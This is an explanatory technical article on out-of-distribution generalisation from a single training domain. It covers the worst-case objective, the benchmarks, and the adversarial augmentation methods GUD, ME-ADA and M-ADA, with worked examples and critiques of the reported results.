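# Out-of-distribution generalisation from a single training domain

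## The problem of training on one domain and testing on others

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to work on data that differ systematically from its training data. In single-source domain generalisation, a strict version of the problem, the model learns from one kind of data, such as clean photographs or one hospital's scans, and must work on kinds it was not trained on. Ordinary training does badly at this even when the task is easy. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, trained a small image classifier on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on four other collections of digits. It labelled 76.94% of the images correctly on USPS (handwritten postal codes), 52.72% on MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), 39.65% on SYN (computer-generated digits) and 27.83% on SVHN (photographs of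 house numbers). The average was 49.29%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

A 7 means the same thing in all five collections, and only its appearance changes. The same kind of change occurs in applications where errors are more serious. Medical segmentation software can lose accuracy when the scanner or the patient population changes, and a driving system can misjudge road edges or pedestrians in unfamiliar weather. Both examples come from the survey *Domain Generalization Through Data Augmentation* (2025).

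Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define a domain as data sampled from one joint distribution over inputs and labels. In practice a domain has its own style or recording conditions: photographs, sketches, foggy street scenes. The source domain supplies the training data. A target domain is one on which people test or use the model, and it stays out of training altogether. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it picks the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss on the $n$ source examples:

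$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. With enough examples, the average approximates the loss on new data from the same distribution, but it is not guaranteed to approximate the loss on data from a different one. ERM is the baseline for every method in this field, and the 49.29% above is an ERM result.

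### What one source domain leaves out

Two related problems give the learner more information. In domain adaptation, it has target data during training, with unlabelled inputs in the unsupervised form and a few labels as well in the semi-supervised form. These inputs show how the target looks, but collecting them requires knowing the target in advance. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot's vision system, for which every new task, environment and camera set-up produces another target, often identifiable only after deployment. Multi-source domain generalisation provides no target data but several labelled source domains. The single-source problem provides neither target data nor multiple sources, so the learner cannot use target data for alignment, calibration or adaptation, as stated in the formal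 definition in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026).

With only one training domain, a learner cannot check which features predict the label across domains. Suppose a training set contains photographs and sketches of elephants. Grey skin predicts the label in the photographs but is missing from the sketches, while the outline of the trunk predicts it in both. A learner can compare the two and find out that colour is the less reliable clue. Without the sketches, grey skin and the trunk both predict the label "elephant", and nothing in the data shows which of them will change in the next domain. Multi-source algorithms depend on this kind of comparison. According to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), each assumes some invariance across domains and estimates it from the training datasets. A single dataset contains no variation between domains from which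 to estimate it.

More images from the same source do not make up for the lack of other sources. Wang and colleagues discuss a theoretical bound on how far a classifier's measured risk can differ from its true average risk over all possible domains, given $M$ source domains with $n$ examples each. One part of the bound shrinks as $n$ grows. Another shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so at $M=1$ it is the same whether the one hospital contributes a thousand scans or a million. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so the real error may be far smaller, and it assumes that sources and targets all come from one common distribution over domains.

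*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of training domains that nearly matches its upper bound, so some problems require many domains. But the paper also describes a problem that a purpose-built algorithm can solve without seeing any training domain, so knowledge about the problem can take the place of domains. Single-source methods try to supply such knowledge through simulated domains, which are sets of altered source examples that stand in for an unseen domain during training. The methods differ mainly in how they build these sets.

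### The worst-case objective

Both Volpi and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues start from the same formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{\mathcal{T}:\,D(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta;\mathcal{T})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta;\mathcal{T})$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example from a candidate target $\mathcal{T}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over all the examples $\mathcal{T}$ can produce. The source domain is $\mathcal{S}$, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The radius $\rho$ (rho) is the largest distance from the source that the designer wants to cover. The supremum, $\sup$, is in effect the highest expected loss on any target within that radius. Minimising over $\theta$ gives the parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible.

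Training of this kind is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). It takes the worst case over a set of distributions called the uncertainty set, which in the formula is the ball of radius $\rho$ around the source. At $\rho=0$ the ball contains only the source, and the objective becomes the expected source loss that ERM approximates. At a larger $\rho$, a solution whose worst-case expected loss is 0.4 is guaranteed an expected loss of at most 0.4 on every target in the ball, but this guarantee doesn't cover targets outside it.

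*Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) instead defines the single-source goal as minimising the expected loss averaged over the possible targets. The average and the worst case can favour different models. A model with 90% accuracy on one target and 30% on another has a better average (60%) than a model with 58% on both, but its worst case is much lower (30% versus 58%). The literature is not always consistent about which goal it uses. For example, Qiao and colleagues derive their method from the worst-case formula but report mean accuracies.

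The formula needs a distance $D$, and the usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one distribution's mass so that it becomes another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$D(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[c\big((X,Y),(X',Y')\big)\right]$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of couplings. A coupling $M$ is a transport plan: it fixes how much mass goes from each labelled point $(X,Y)$ of $P$ to each labelled point $(X',Y')$ of $Q$. The cost of each move is $c$, and the infimum, $\inf$, selects the cheapest plan. Volpi and colleagues set $c$ to half the squared distance between two examples with the same label, and to infinity if the labels differ, so that no plan can turn a 3 into an 8.

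For example, suppose each image of the digit 3 is described by one number, its stroke thickness. In the source, half of the images have thickness 1 and half have thickness 2. In the target, half have thickness 2 and half have thickness 4. One transport plan leaves the images at 2 in place and moves those at 1 to 4, at an average cost of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 3^2=2.25$. Another moves the images at 1 to 2, at a cost of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1^2=0.25$, and those at 2 to 4, at a cost of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 2^2=1$. No plan has a lower total cost than the second, so the distance is 1.25. An uncertainty set of radius 1 would therefore exclude this target, while one of radius 1.5 would include it.

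Volpi and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it allows a target to contain inputs that never occur in the source. Other common distances handle this case poorly. Total variation, for instance, compares how much probability two distributions give to the same sets of inputs, so it takes its maximum value whenever they have no input in common. Grey digits would then be exactly as far from slightly tinted digits as from photographs of house numbers. The Wasserstein distance grows gradually with the size of the change, so a radius $\rho$ can limit how far the target may differ from the source. Researchers must still decide whether to measure the change in raw pixels or in feature space (a network's internal representations), and how large $\rho$ should be. Volpi and colleagues call the unknown size of $\rho$ a key practical difficulty, and tuning it without target data is hard.

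### Why no method works on every target

A classifier might be trained to sort tomatoes into ripe and unripe using photographs from one source farm, where every ripe tomato is large and red and every unripe one is small and green. It could then be tested on two target farms with identical sets of photographs, all showing large green tomatoes. The first farm grows an ordinary variety, so its tomatoes are unripe. The second grows a variety that stays green when ripe, and its tomatoes are ripe. Because the same images have opposite labels, a classifier that is right on a share $a$ of the first farm's images is right on $1-a$ of the second's. Its average accuracy over the two farms is therefore 50% whatever the method, so its accuracy on the worse farm can never exceed 50%.

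Both farms are consistent with everything in the source. Assuming that the same fixed rule links images to labels in the source and the target does not help, because "red means ripe" and "large means ripe" both fit the source perfectly. Choosing between them requires knowledge about tomatoes from outside the training data.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if a representation learned without information about the target helps on some target, there are infinitely many others on which it does worse than predicting from a constant. The proof builds these targets by relabelling a point. The rest of their data can follow the source distribution, so they need not look unusual. Learners that have unlabelled target data still need assumptions, because their success depends on similarities between the source and target distributions (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010,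 *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*).

Theorists who prove positive results impose some restriction. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) rules out the tomato case by assuming that different underlying causes can produce the same input only if they imply the same label probabilities. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that its standard route to a guarantee fails for unrestricted domains but works, given enough training domains, if the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain. *Rural Readiness* (2026), which studies adversarially chosen domains, assumes that at least one classifier works across all the source domains. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that a guarantee needs structural assumptions connecting the region the learner observes to the region where it is evaluated.

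The worst-case objective also depends on an assumption, set by the choice of $D$ and $\rho$. Suppose all unripe tomatoes are at position 0 on some feature and all ripe ones are at position 2, in equal numbers. Under the cost from above, moving both groups to position 1 has an average cost of $\tfrac12\cdot 1^2=0.5$. Ripe and unripe tomatoes are then identical, and no classifier can do better than chance. So for any $\rho\geq 0.5$, the uncertainty set contains a target that nobody can classify, and the guarantee is worthless. Raising $\rho$ to cover more realistic shifts also adds more such targets. The method works to the extent that realistic shifts are smaller under $D$ than shifts that make the classes indistinguishable.

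Something like this trade shows up in the digit experiments. One of the methods that Qiao and colleagues tested, d-SNE, pulls examples of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. It raised accuracy on USPS from ERM's 76.94% to 93.16%, and on each of the other three collections it ended between 1.6 and 1.8 points below ERM. USPS closely resembles MNIST. A method that helps with near targets may do nothing for far ones, and an average over four collections can conceal that. (d-SNE's average is 52.05%, which looks like a modest all-round gain.)

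### The recurring benchmarks

Five benchmarks are common, and they define a domain differently. In **Digits**, each domain is a whole dataset. Models are trained on the first 10,000 MNIST images and tested on the four other datasets from the opening example. Researchers resize all images to 32×32 pixels and repeat the single grey channel of MNIST and USPS to make three channels, so that all images have the same format.

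**CIFAR-10-C** applies corruptions to the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and each type of corruption is a domain. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity. They added four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for validation, so that nobody would need to tune a model on the test corruptions. Qiao and colleagues use all 19 as unseen test domains, which broadens the test but leaves none of the corruptions meant for validation. The accuracy of ERM falls from 87.8% at severity level 1 to 56.1% at level 5. It also varies widely with the type of corruption, and at level 5 is 75.36% under spatter but only 25.65% under impulse noise. Some results are given as mean corruption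 error (mCE), which Qiao and colleagues calculate by dividing a method's error on each corruption by ERM's error and averaging the ratios, so a value below 1 is an improvement on ERM.

In **PACS**, a domain is a style of depiction. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, collected 9,991 images of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They wanted a harder benchmark than the older, photograph-only ones, on which a plain network trained on all the sources together matched or beat the purpose-built methods of the time. PACS began as a multi-source benchmark, but in the single-source version researchers train on one style and test on the other three. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. A model trained on sketches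 has more than twice as many examples as one trained on photographs, which makes it harder to compare sources.

The domains in **Office-Home** also differ in style, but the dataset has many more classes, with about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced it and reports experiments on all 12 pairs of one source and one target domain. The four domains are Art, Clipart, Product (objects without a background, from Amazon's website) and Real-World (ordinary camera pictures). Art includes both sketches and paintings, which PACS treats as separate domains, since whoever builds a dataset decides where to draw the boundaries.

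**SYNTHIA** consists of computer-generated street scenes, and the task is semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Each domain combines a place (a highway, a New York-like city or an old European town) with a condition (dawn, fog, night, spring or winter). Volpi and colleagues sampled 900 images per source domain from the left front camera, and Qiao and colleagues did the same. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. Scores vary widely between targets. An ERM model that Qiao and colleagues trained on the highway at dawn scored 52.78% in the European town at dawn and 0.93% in the New York-like city at night.

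None of the five benchmarks contains medical scans, although researchers often cite changes of scanner and hospital as reasons for this work. All the shifts tested in CIFAR-10-C and SYNTHIA are synthetic, as are two of the four targets in Digits. A gain on these benchmarks is evidence of better generalisation to the kinds of shift their builders thought of.

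## Adversarial data augmentation close to the source

Solving the worst-case objective exactly would require searching every distribution within radius $\rho$ of the source for the one on which the current model does worst. Volpi and colleagues replaced this with a separate search for each training image, which gradient methods can do approximately. Their algorithm alters source images to raise the model's loss on them, adds the altered images to the training set with their original labels, trains on the larger set and repeats. Later papers call the method GUD, after the paper's title, or ADA, for adversarial data augmentation.

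### Distance in feature space

Putting a coloured background behind a grey 7 changes most of the image's pixels, but the digit is still a 7. Rubbing out the left edge of an 8 changes only a few pixels and turns it into a 3. A ball in pixel space large enough to include the first change therefore also includes the second, and the altered 8 would still be labelled 8.

Volpi and colleagues measure distance in feature space for this reason. Let $g(x)$ be the output of the network's last hidden layer for image $x$. The transport cost, now computed between features, is

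$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}$$

where the last term is, as before, the infinite cost of changing a label. They rely on earlier findings that distances between the representations in large networks tend to match differences in what images show. A new background should then cost little and a new digit a lot. But $g$ belongs to the network in training, so the distance changes with the weights, and a poor network gives a poor distance.

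They tested the choice of distance on the digit task by running one round of the method with each kind. The feature-space version generalised better to the unseen datasets.

### From a constraint to a penalty

The search over distributions becomes manageable in two steps. Volpi and colleagues first drop the fixed radius and charge a price $\gamma$ (gamma) for each unit of distance from the source $P_0$:

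$$\sup_{P}\ \big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\big\}$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average cost of the cheapest transport plan, computed with $c_\theta$. Subtracting the cost of the cheapest plan is the same as picking the plan that leaves the largest difference, so the search over $P$ becomes a search over transport plans that start from the source. Such a plan can send each source example anywhere, and where one example goes places no restriction on the others. The best plan therefore chooses the best destination for each example separately, and the whole expression equals the source average of

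$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x,y))=\sup_{x'}\ \big\{\ell(\theta;(x',y))-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x',y),(x,y)\big)\big\}$$

This is the penalised inner problem of finding the altered image $x'$ that maximises the loss minus a penalty for its distance from $x$. The label stays at $y$ because the penalty for changing it is infinite.

For example, suppose an image is a single number $x$, its feature is also $x$, and the loss at $x'$ is $2x'$. The inner problem is then to maximise $2x'-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(x'-x)^2$. Its derivative, $2-\gamma(x'-x)$, is zero when the shift $x'-x$ equals $2/\gamma$, so the example moves by 0.5 at $\gamma=4$ and by 2 at $\gamma=1$. Half the squared shift, $\tfrac12(2/\gamma)^2$, is 0.125 at $\gamma=4$ and 2 at $\gamma=1$. A larger $\gamma$ thus corresponds to a smaller radius $\rho$, but the designer sets $\gamma$ and only finds out the corresponding $\rho$ afterwards.

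A maximum exists here because the loss is a straight line. With a loss of $x'^2$, the penalty has to outweigh the loss's curvature. At $\gamma=4$ the best choice is $x'=2x$, but at $\gamma=1$ the objective grows without limit as $x'$ moves away. GUD adapts the training procedure in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017). That paper shows that if the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ exceeds the fastest rate at which its slope can change, the inner problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent reaches quickly. This is harder to guarantee in feature space, because the penalty is a complicated function of the pixels. Volpi and colleagues say that the condition they need holds for linear networks, and they call their procedure for deep networks heuristic.

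### The algorithm

GUD starts with the $n$ source images and repeats these steps $K$ times:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a fixed number of steps (100 in the digit experiments).
2. Draw $n$ examples from the dataset.
3. Hold the weights fixed and change the pixels of each example by gradient ascent (15 steps for digits), with step size $\eta$:
$$x'\leftarrow x'+\eta\,\nabla_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;(x',y))-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x',y),(x,y)\big)\big\}$$
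4. Add the altered images to the dataset with the labels of their originals.

After the last round, the method trains the network on the enlarged dataset. Starting from 10,000 MNIST images, four rounds produce a dataset of 50,000. The ascent steps make the method slow. Sinha and colleagues put the running time of their similar procedure at five to ten times that of ERM.

Step 2 also draws images from earlier rounds, so movement can accumulate. In the one-dimensional case with $\gamma=4$, an example that goes through three rounds moves by 1.5 in total if the slope of the loss stays at 2. In a real run the slope changes, because the network trains on the altered images between rounds.

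Training on the altered images is meant to lower $\phi_\gamma$. If $x'$ is the exact maximiser, the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at $x'$, so a normal training step on the altered image is enough. Strictly, this equality assumes that the cost is fixed, but $c_\theta$ also depends on the weights.

For large $\gamma$, Volpi and colleagues also work out approximately what the method does. Writing $z=g(x)$ for the features, they show that the features move by roughly $\tfrac1\gamma\nabla_z\ell$, as in the example, where the gradient is 2. The loss after the move is then roughly

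$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\nabla_z\ell\rVert_2^2$$

(The theorem as printed lacks the factor of one half, but the proof includes it, and it agrees with the example, where $\phi_\gamma-\ell$ is $2/\gamma$.) In a standard classifier, the extra term is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it is usually larger when the prediction is uncertain or wrong. So when $\gamma$ is large, GUD comes close to ordinary training plus a penalty on uncertain predictions for source images. This is much more modest than simulating a new domain. The result also assumes that every possible feature vector can be produced by some image, which is false for the many networks whose last hidden layer outputs only non-negative numbers.

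### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove a bound on the worst case that a researcher can compute from training data. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability, for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows. In the one-dimensional case with $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=2$, the bound without $\varepsilon_n$ is the average source loss plus 4. Moving every example by 2 costs exactly 2 and raises the loss by exactly 4, so here the bound is tight.

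The bound applies only inside the ball, and checking whether a given target lies there requires target data to measure its distance. The sampling error can also be large, and Sinha and colleagues warn that the bounds may be too loose for security-critical applications.

The bound also requires $\phi_\gamma$ to be the true maximum. If gradient ascent stops early or at a lower peak, the value is too small, and the computed bound may be below the real worst case. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), and their guarantees rely on smooth units and a large $\gamma$. They acknowledge that at small $\gamma$ the method is a heuristic like its competitors. But small $\gamma$ corresponds to large shifts, where a guarantee matters most for domain generalisation.

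Their distance is also fixed in advance and is computed on the raw inputs. GUD's distance depends on the final network, so any ball around the source contains whatever that network places near it. Volpi and colleagues use the theory as motivation and report accuracies rather than certificates.

### Results on digits and street scenes

For the digit task, Volpi and colleagues tried eleven values of $\gamma$, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, and one to four rounds, averaging each setting over 20 runs. With $\gamma=1$ and four rounds, accuracy rose from ERM's 28.3% to 33.5% on SVHN, from 54.8% to 58.4% on MNIST-M and from 40.6% to 44.1% on SYN, but fell from 78.9% to 76.8% on USPS. The average over the four targets rose from 50.7% to 53.2%.

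None of the 44 settings beat ERM on USPS, although most were only one or two points worse. Volpi and colleagues explain that USPS is so similar to MNIST that a procedure built for the worst case never explores the region where USPS lies. The gains on the other three targets were modest but fairly dependable, and with two rounds, every value of $\gamma$ beat ERM on all three. GUD also beat dropout on those targets. Dropout is a standard regularisation method that switches off random units during training.

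$\gamma$ had little effect on these results. After four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as $\gamma$ varied over ten orders of magnitude, with no clear trend. At the low end, this is probably because the ascent is limited to 15 steps. In the one-dimensional example, the optimal shift at $\gamma=10^{-6}$ is two million, but 15 steps of size 1 on a slope of 2 can move an example by at most 30. The number of steps then sets the distance, and the penalty has almost no effect.

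Volpi and colleagues also compared GUD with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that uses unlabelled target images. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. GUD was better on SYN without training on any SYN images, and ADDA did not converge on SVHN.

The street-scene experiments on SYNTHIA used one round and $\gamma=1$ throughout, a value that Volpi and colleagues call arbitrary. Models trained on each of the five highway conditions improved on all ten of their targets in the other two places. The model trained on the highway at night improved most, with its average mIoU rising from 13.1% to 21.8%. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the strong bias towards dark scenes that a model learns from night images alone. Models trained in the New York-like city had less consistent results. The one trained there in spring got worse on nine of its ten targets, and its average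 fell from 20.2% to 17.9%.

### The ensemble over penalty values

Without target data, nobody can tell which $\gamma$ suits the target, and different targets may need different values. Volpi and colleagues therefore trained seven models, with $\gamma=1, 10^{-1},\dots,10^{-6}$, each intended for shifts of a different size. For every test image, they use the prediction of the most confident model.

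Combining networks usually helps even when they differ only in their random starting weights, so Volpi and colleagues compared the GUD ensemble with an ensemble of seven differently initialised ERM models. The GUD ensemble did better than the ERM ensemble on the three more distant targets, and better than single GUD models. It improved with more rounds, but again gave no improvement on USPS. They report these results only as a bar chart.

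The control makes it unlikely that combining models explains the whole gain over ERM. It doesn't show that varying $\gamma$ is responsible, since single models did about equally well at all seven values. Seven GUD models with the same $\gamma$ and different initialisations would have been a better test. The selection rule is risky because a network can be confident and wrong on an image unlike anything in its training set. The rule also doesn't carry over directly to segmentation, so the SYNTHIA experiments use single models. Qiao and colleagues object to the computation needed for a series of models and train just one.

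### Maximum-entropy augmentation

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, start from the complaint that raising the loss does not by itself move images far enough from the source. Their method, ME-ADA, adds the entropy of the model's prediction to the inner problem:

$$\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;(x',y))+\beta\,h(\theta;x')-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x',y),(x,y)\big)\big\},\qquad h(\theta;x')=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

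Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. Suppose the model assigns only 0.1 to the correct class for an altered image of a 3. The loss is $-\ln 0.1\approx2.30$ whether the remaining 0.9 goes to the class "8" or is spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The entropy is 0.33 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. GUD therefore scores the two images equally, while ME-ADA scores the second higher because the model's prediction is more uncertain.

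The argument for the term comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation $Z$ keeps the information in the input $X$ that predicts the label and discards the rest. Training under this principle minimises the usual loss plus $\beta I(X;Z)$, where the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the amount of information $Z$ contains about $X$. The search for hard images maximises the same sum, so it should favour images that the network compresses badly, which Zhao and colleagues expect to be far from the source.

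Computing $I(X;Z)$ is not feasible for images, so they use a lower bound. The network derives its predicted label $\hat Y$ from $Z$ alone, which means that $\hat Y$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Z$ does:

$$I(X;Z)\ \ge\ I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X)=H(\hat Y)$$

$H$ is entropy, and $H(\hat Y\mid X)$ is zero because a network with fixed weights always assigns the same label to the same image. Zhao and colleagues then estimate $H(\hat Y)$ by averaging $h$ over the images.

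The last step of the argument is weak. $H(\hat Y)$ measures how varied the predicted labels are across the dataset, while $h$ measures how unsure the model is about one image. With ten balanced classes, a model that labels every image correctly and with certainty has $H(\hat Y)=\ln10\approx2.30$, but $h$ is zero for every image. If the model instead gave all ten classes equal probability on every image, $h$ would be 2.30 throughout, and a label drawn from those probabilities would reveal nothing about the image. A higher $h$ can therefore mean less information. Zhao and colleagues also give a simpler interpretation that doesn't depend on this step, which is that the term produces images on which the current model is uncertain.

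Whatever the reason, the term helped in their experiments. They repeated the digit task with three rounds, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=10$, and averaged ten runs (accuracy in %):

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.95 | 55.96 | 43.85 | 79.92 | 52.92 |
| GUD | 35.70 | 58.65 | 47.18 | 80.40 | 55.48 |
| ME-ADA | 42.00 | 63.98 | 49.80 | 79.10 | 58.72 |
| ME-ADA, Bayesian network | 42.56 | 63.27 | 50.39 | 81.04 | 59.32 |

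ME-ADA's average is 3.2 points above GUD's, and on SVHN the difference is 6.3 points. The Bayesian version adds another 0.6 points. It learns a distribution over weights instead of a single set, which gives a better estimate of the model's uncertainty.

All three groups trained on 10,000 MNIST images, but ERM's average was 49.3% for Qiao and colleagues, 50.7% for Volpi and colleagues and 52.9% for Zhao and colleagues. This 3.6-point spread is larger than GUD's average gain over ERM in either Volpi's experiments (2.5 points) or Zhao's (2.6 points), so comparing a method's score from one paper with a baseline from another is not very informative.

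Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 15 corruptions and four architectures, was 71.0% with standard training, 75.1% with GUD and 80.5% with ME-ADA. The methods ranked the same on CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes (44.4%, 48.6% and 52.3%). But Mixup, a much simpler method that trains on blends of two images, beat GUD on CIFAR-10-C with 76.5%. ME-ADA's largest gains, of about 25%, were on glass blur and three kinds of noise, while its accuracy dropped slightly on fog, brightness and contrast.

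Zhao and colleagues also report 72.2% accuracy on PACS, compared with 69.9% for GUD. They trained on three pooled styles and tested on the fourth, so this is not a single-source result. They used $\beta=1$ for art and photograph targets and $\beta=100$ for cartoons and sketches. If they picked these values by looking at target accuracy, the target was no longer unseen.

### Domain shift and deliberate attack

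These methods are called "adversarial" because of how they make training images, but they address domain shift, not adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone computes a change to an input to make a particular model get it wrong, usually keeping the change too small for a person to notice. In a domain shift, a different camera, drawing style or season changes all the images systematically and often drastically, and the changes aren't aimed at the model's weaknesses.

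Sinha and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on images altered by gradient-based attacks. All the training methods they compared, including ERM, reached at least 99% accuracy on the unaltered test set and differed only under attack. Their method matched or beat the alternatives against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

Volpi and colleagues use the same mathematics for a different aim. They say they depart from imperceptible attacks, and they test only domain shifts. Zhao and colleagues use the word "robustness" in their paper's title, but they test domain shifts and common corruptions, not attacks. Neither paper therefore provides evidence that its models would withstand an attacker.

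Training a model to resist attacks does not make it much more robust to distribution shifts either, at least in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Their baseline of adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks, scored 72.8% on CIFAR-10-C, only 1.8 points above standard training and well below ME-ADA.

### The constraint keeps the new images close

The main objection to GUD is that the penalty used to keep labels valid also keeps the altered images close to the source. Qiao and colleagues write that this penalty "severely" limits how far a simulated domain can move, and *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) repeats the point.

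The loss depends on an image only through its features. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of feature distance, then no distribution within radius $\rho$ can have an expected loss more than $L\sqrt{2\rho}$ above that of the source. In the one-dimensional example, where $L=2$, a radius of 0.125 allows a rise of at most 1. A small ball in feature space therefore contains only targets on which the current model already does almost as well as on the source. This excludes SVHN, where ERM gets 28% right. Changing pixels also does not in itself raise the objective of the inner problem, so nothing in particular pushes an altered MNIST digit towards a coloured background.

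Lowering $\gamma$ widens the ball but makes wrong labels more likely. The infinite cost of a label change does not prevent this, because the algorithm copies the old label without checking that it still fits the altered image. *Adversarial Consistency for Single Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) criticises the method of Qiao and colleagues, which uses the same feature-space constraint, on the grounds that limiting movement in that space cannot guarantee that the content stays the same. If the network's features are poor, the constraint can be too tight for realistic shifts and still too loose to keep the labels correct.

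Later comparisons fit the objection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, describe such perturbations as too localised. Training on one PACS style at a time, they reported average accuracies of 57.80% for ERM, 61.11% for GUD and 60.22% for ME-ADA. On Office-Home the three scored 43.60%, 44.75% and 45.35%. Adding the entropy term to GUD therefore raised accuracy by 0.6 points on Office-Home and lowered it by 0.9 points on PACS. These figures need some caution, because a second table in the same paper lists GUD at 61.62% on PACS, with 60.39% for sketches instead of the first table's 43.66%.

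*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) reached 67.06% on PACS in the first of those tables. It keeps GUD's feature-space penalty but searches over the settings of ordinary image transformations, such as hue and brightness, instead of over individual pixels. It gains 9.3 points over ERM, compared with GUD's 3.3. This suggests that the kind of change the search allows matters more than the penalty, but AdvST also adds other terms to the training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still gives the inability to cover styles far from the source as its reason for generating new domains with a text-to-image model.

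Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, and the direction of the change seems to matter as well. If GUD's images were merely too close to MNIST, the nearest target, USPS, should benefit most. Instead, it was the one target that did not benefit in the experiments of Volpi and colleagues, although GUD gained half a point on it in those of Zhao and colleagues. ME-ADA's results on corruptions also suggest that direction matters, with large gains on noise and small losses on fog and contrast, which alter the whole image smoothly. Qiao and colleagues concentrated on distance. They kept the penalty in feature space and added an auto-encoder term that rewards moving away from the source in pixel space.

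## Generating simulated domains further from the source

M-ADA, short for Meta-Learning based Adversarial Domain Augmentation, is the method that Qiao and colleagues built around this reward. Like GUD, it alters source images by gradient ascent. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it searches for an altered image $x'$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$\ell(\theta;(x',y))\;-\;\alpha\cdot\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2^2\;+\;\beta\,\lVert x'-V(x')\rVert_2^2$$

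The first two terms are GUD's, with $\alpha$ in place of $\gamma$. In the third, $V$ is an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Qiao and colleagues train it on the source images beforehand. $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours images with a high reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between $x'$ and its rebuilt version. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the entropy weight in ME-ADA.) They call the third term a relaxation because it is meant to loosen the feature-space penalty. M-ADA then trains the classifier on the source and altered images with a meta-learning update.

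### Why a high reconstruction error marks an unfamiliar image

For the digit task, $V$ compresses the 3,072 numbers of a colour image into a code of only 20, which is too few to describe an arbitrary image. Training therefore tends to use the code for what varies among MNIST digits, such as slant and stroke thickness, while the decoder learns to supply what is always there, such as the black background. If an altered 7 has a red background, the code can hold little information about that colour, so $V$ rebuilds the 7 on something closer to black and the error is large. Qiao and colleagues call $V$ a one-class discriminator because it learns to tell source images from all others by training only on source images.

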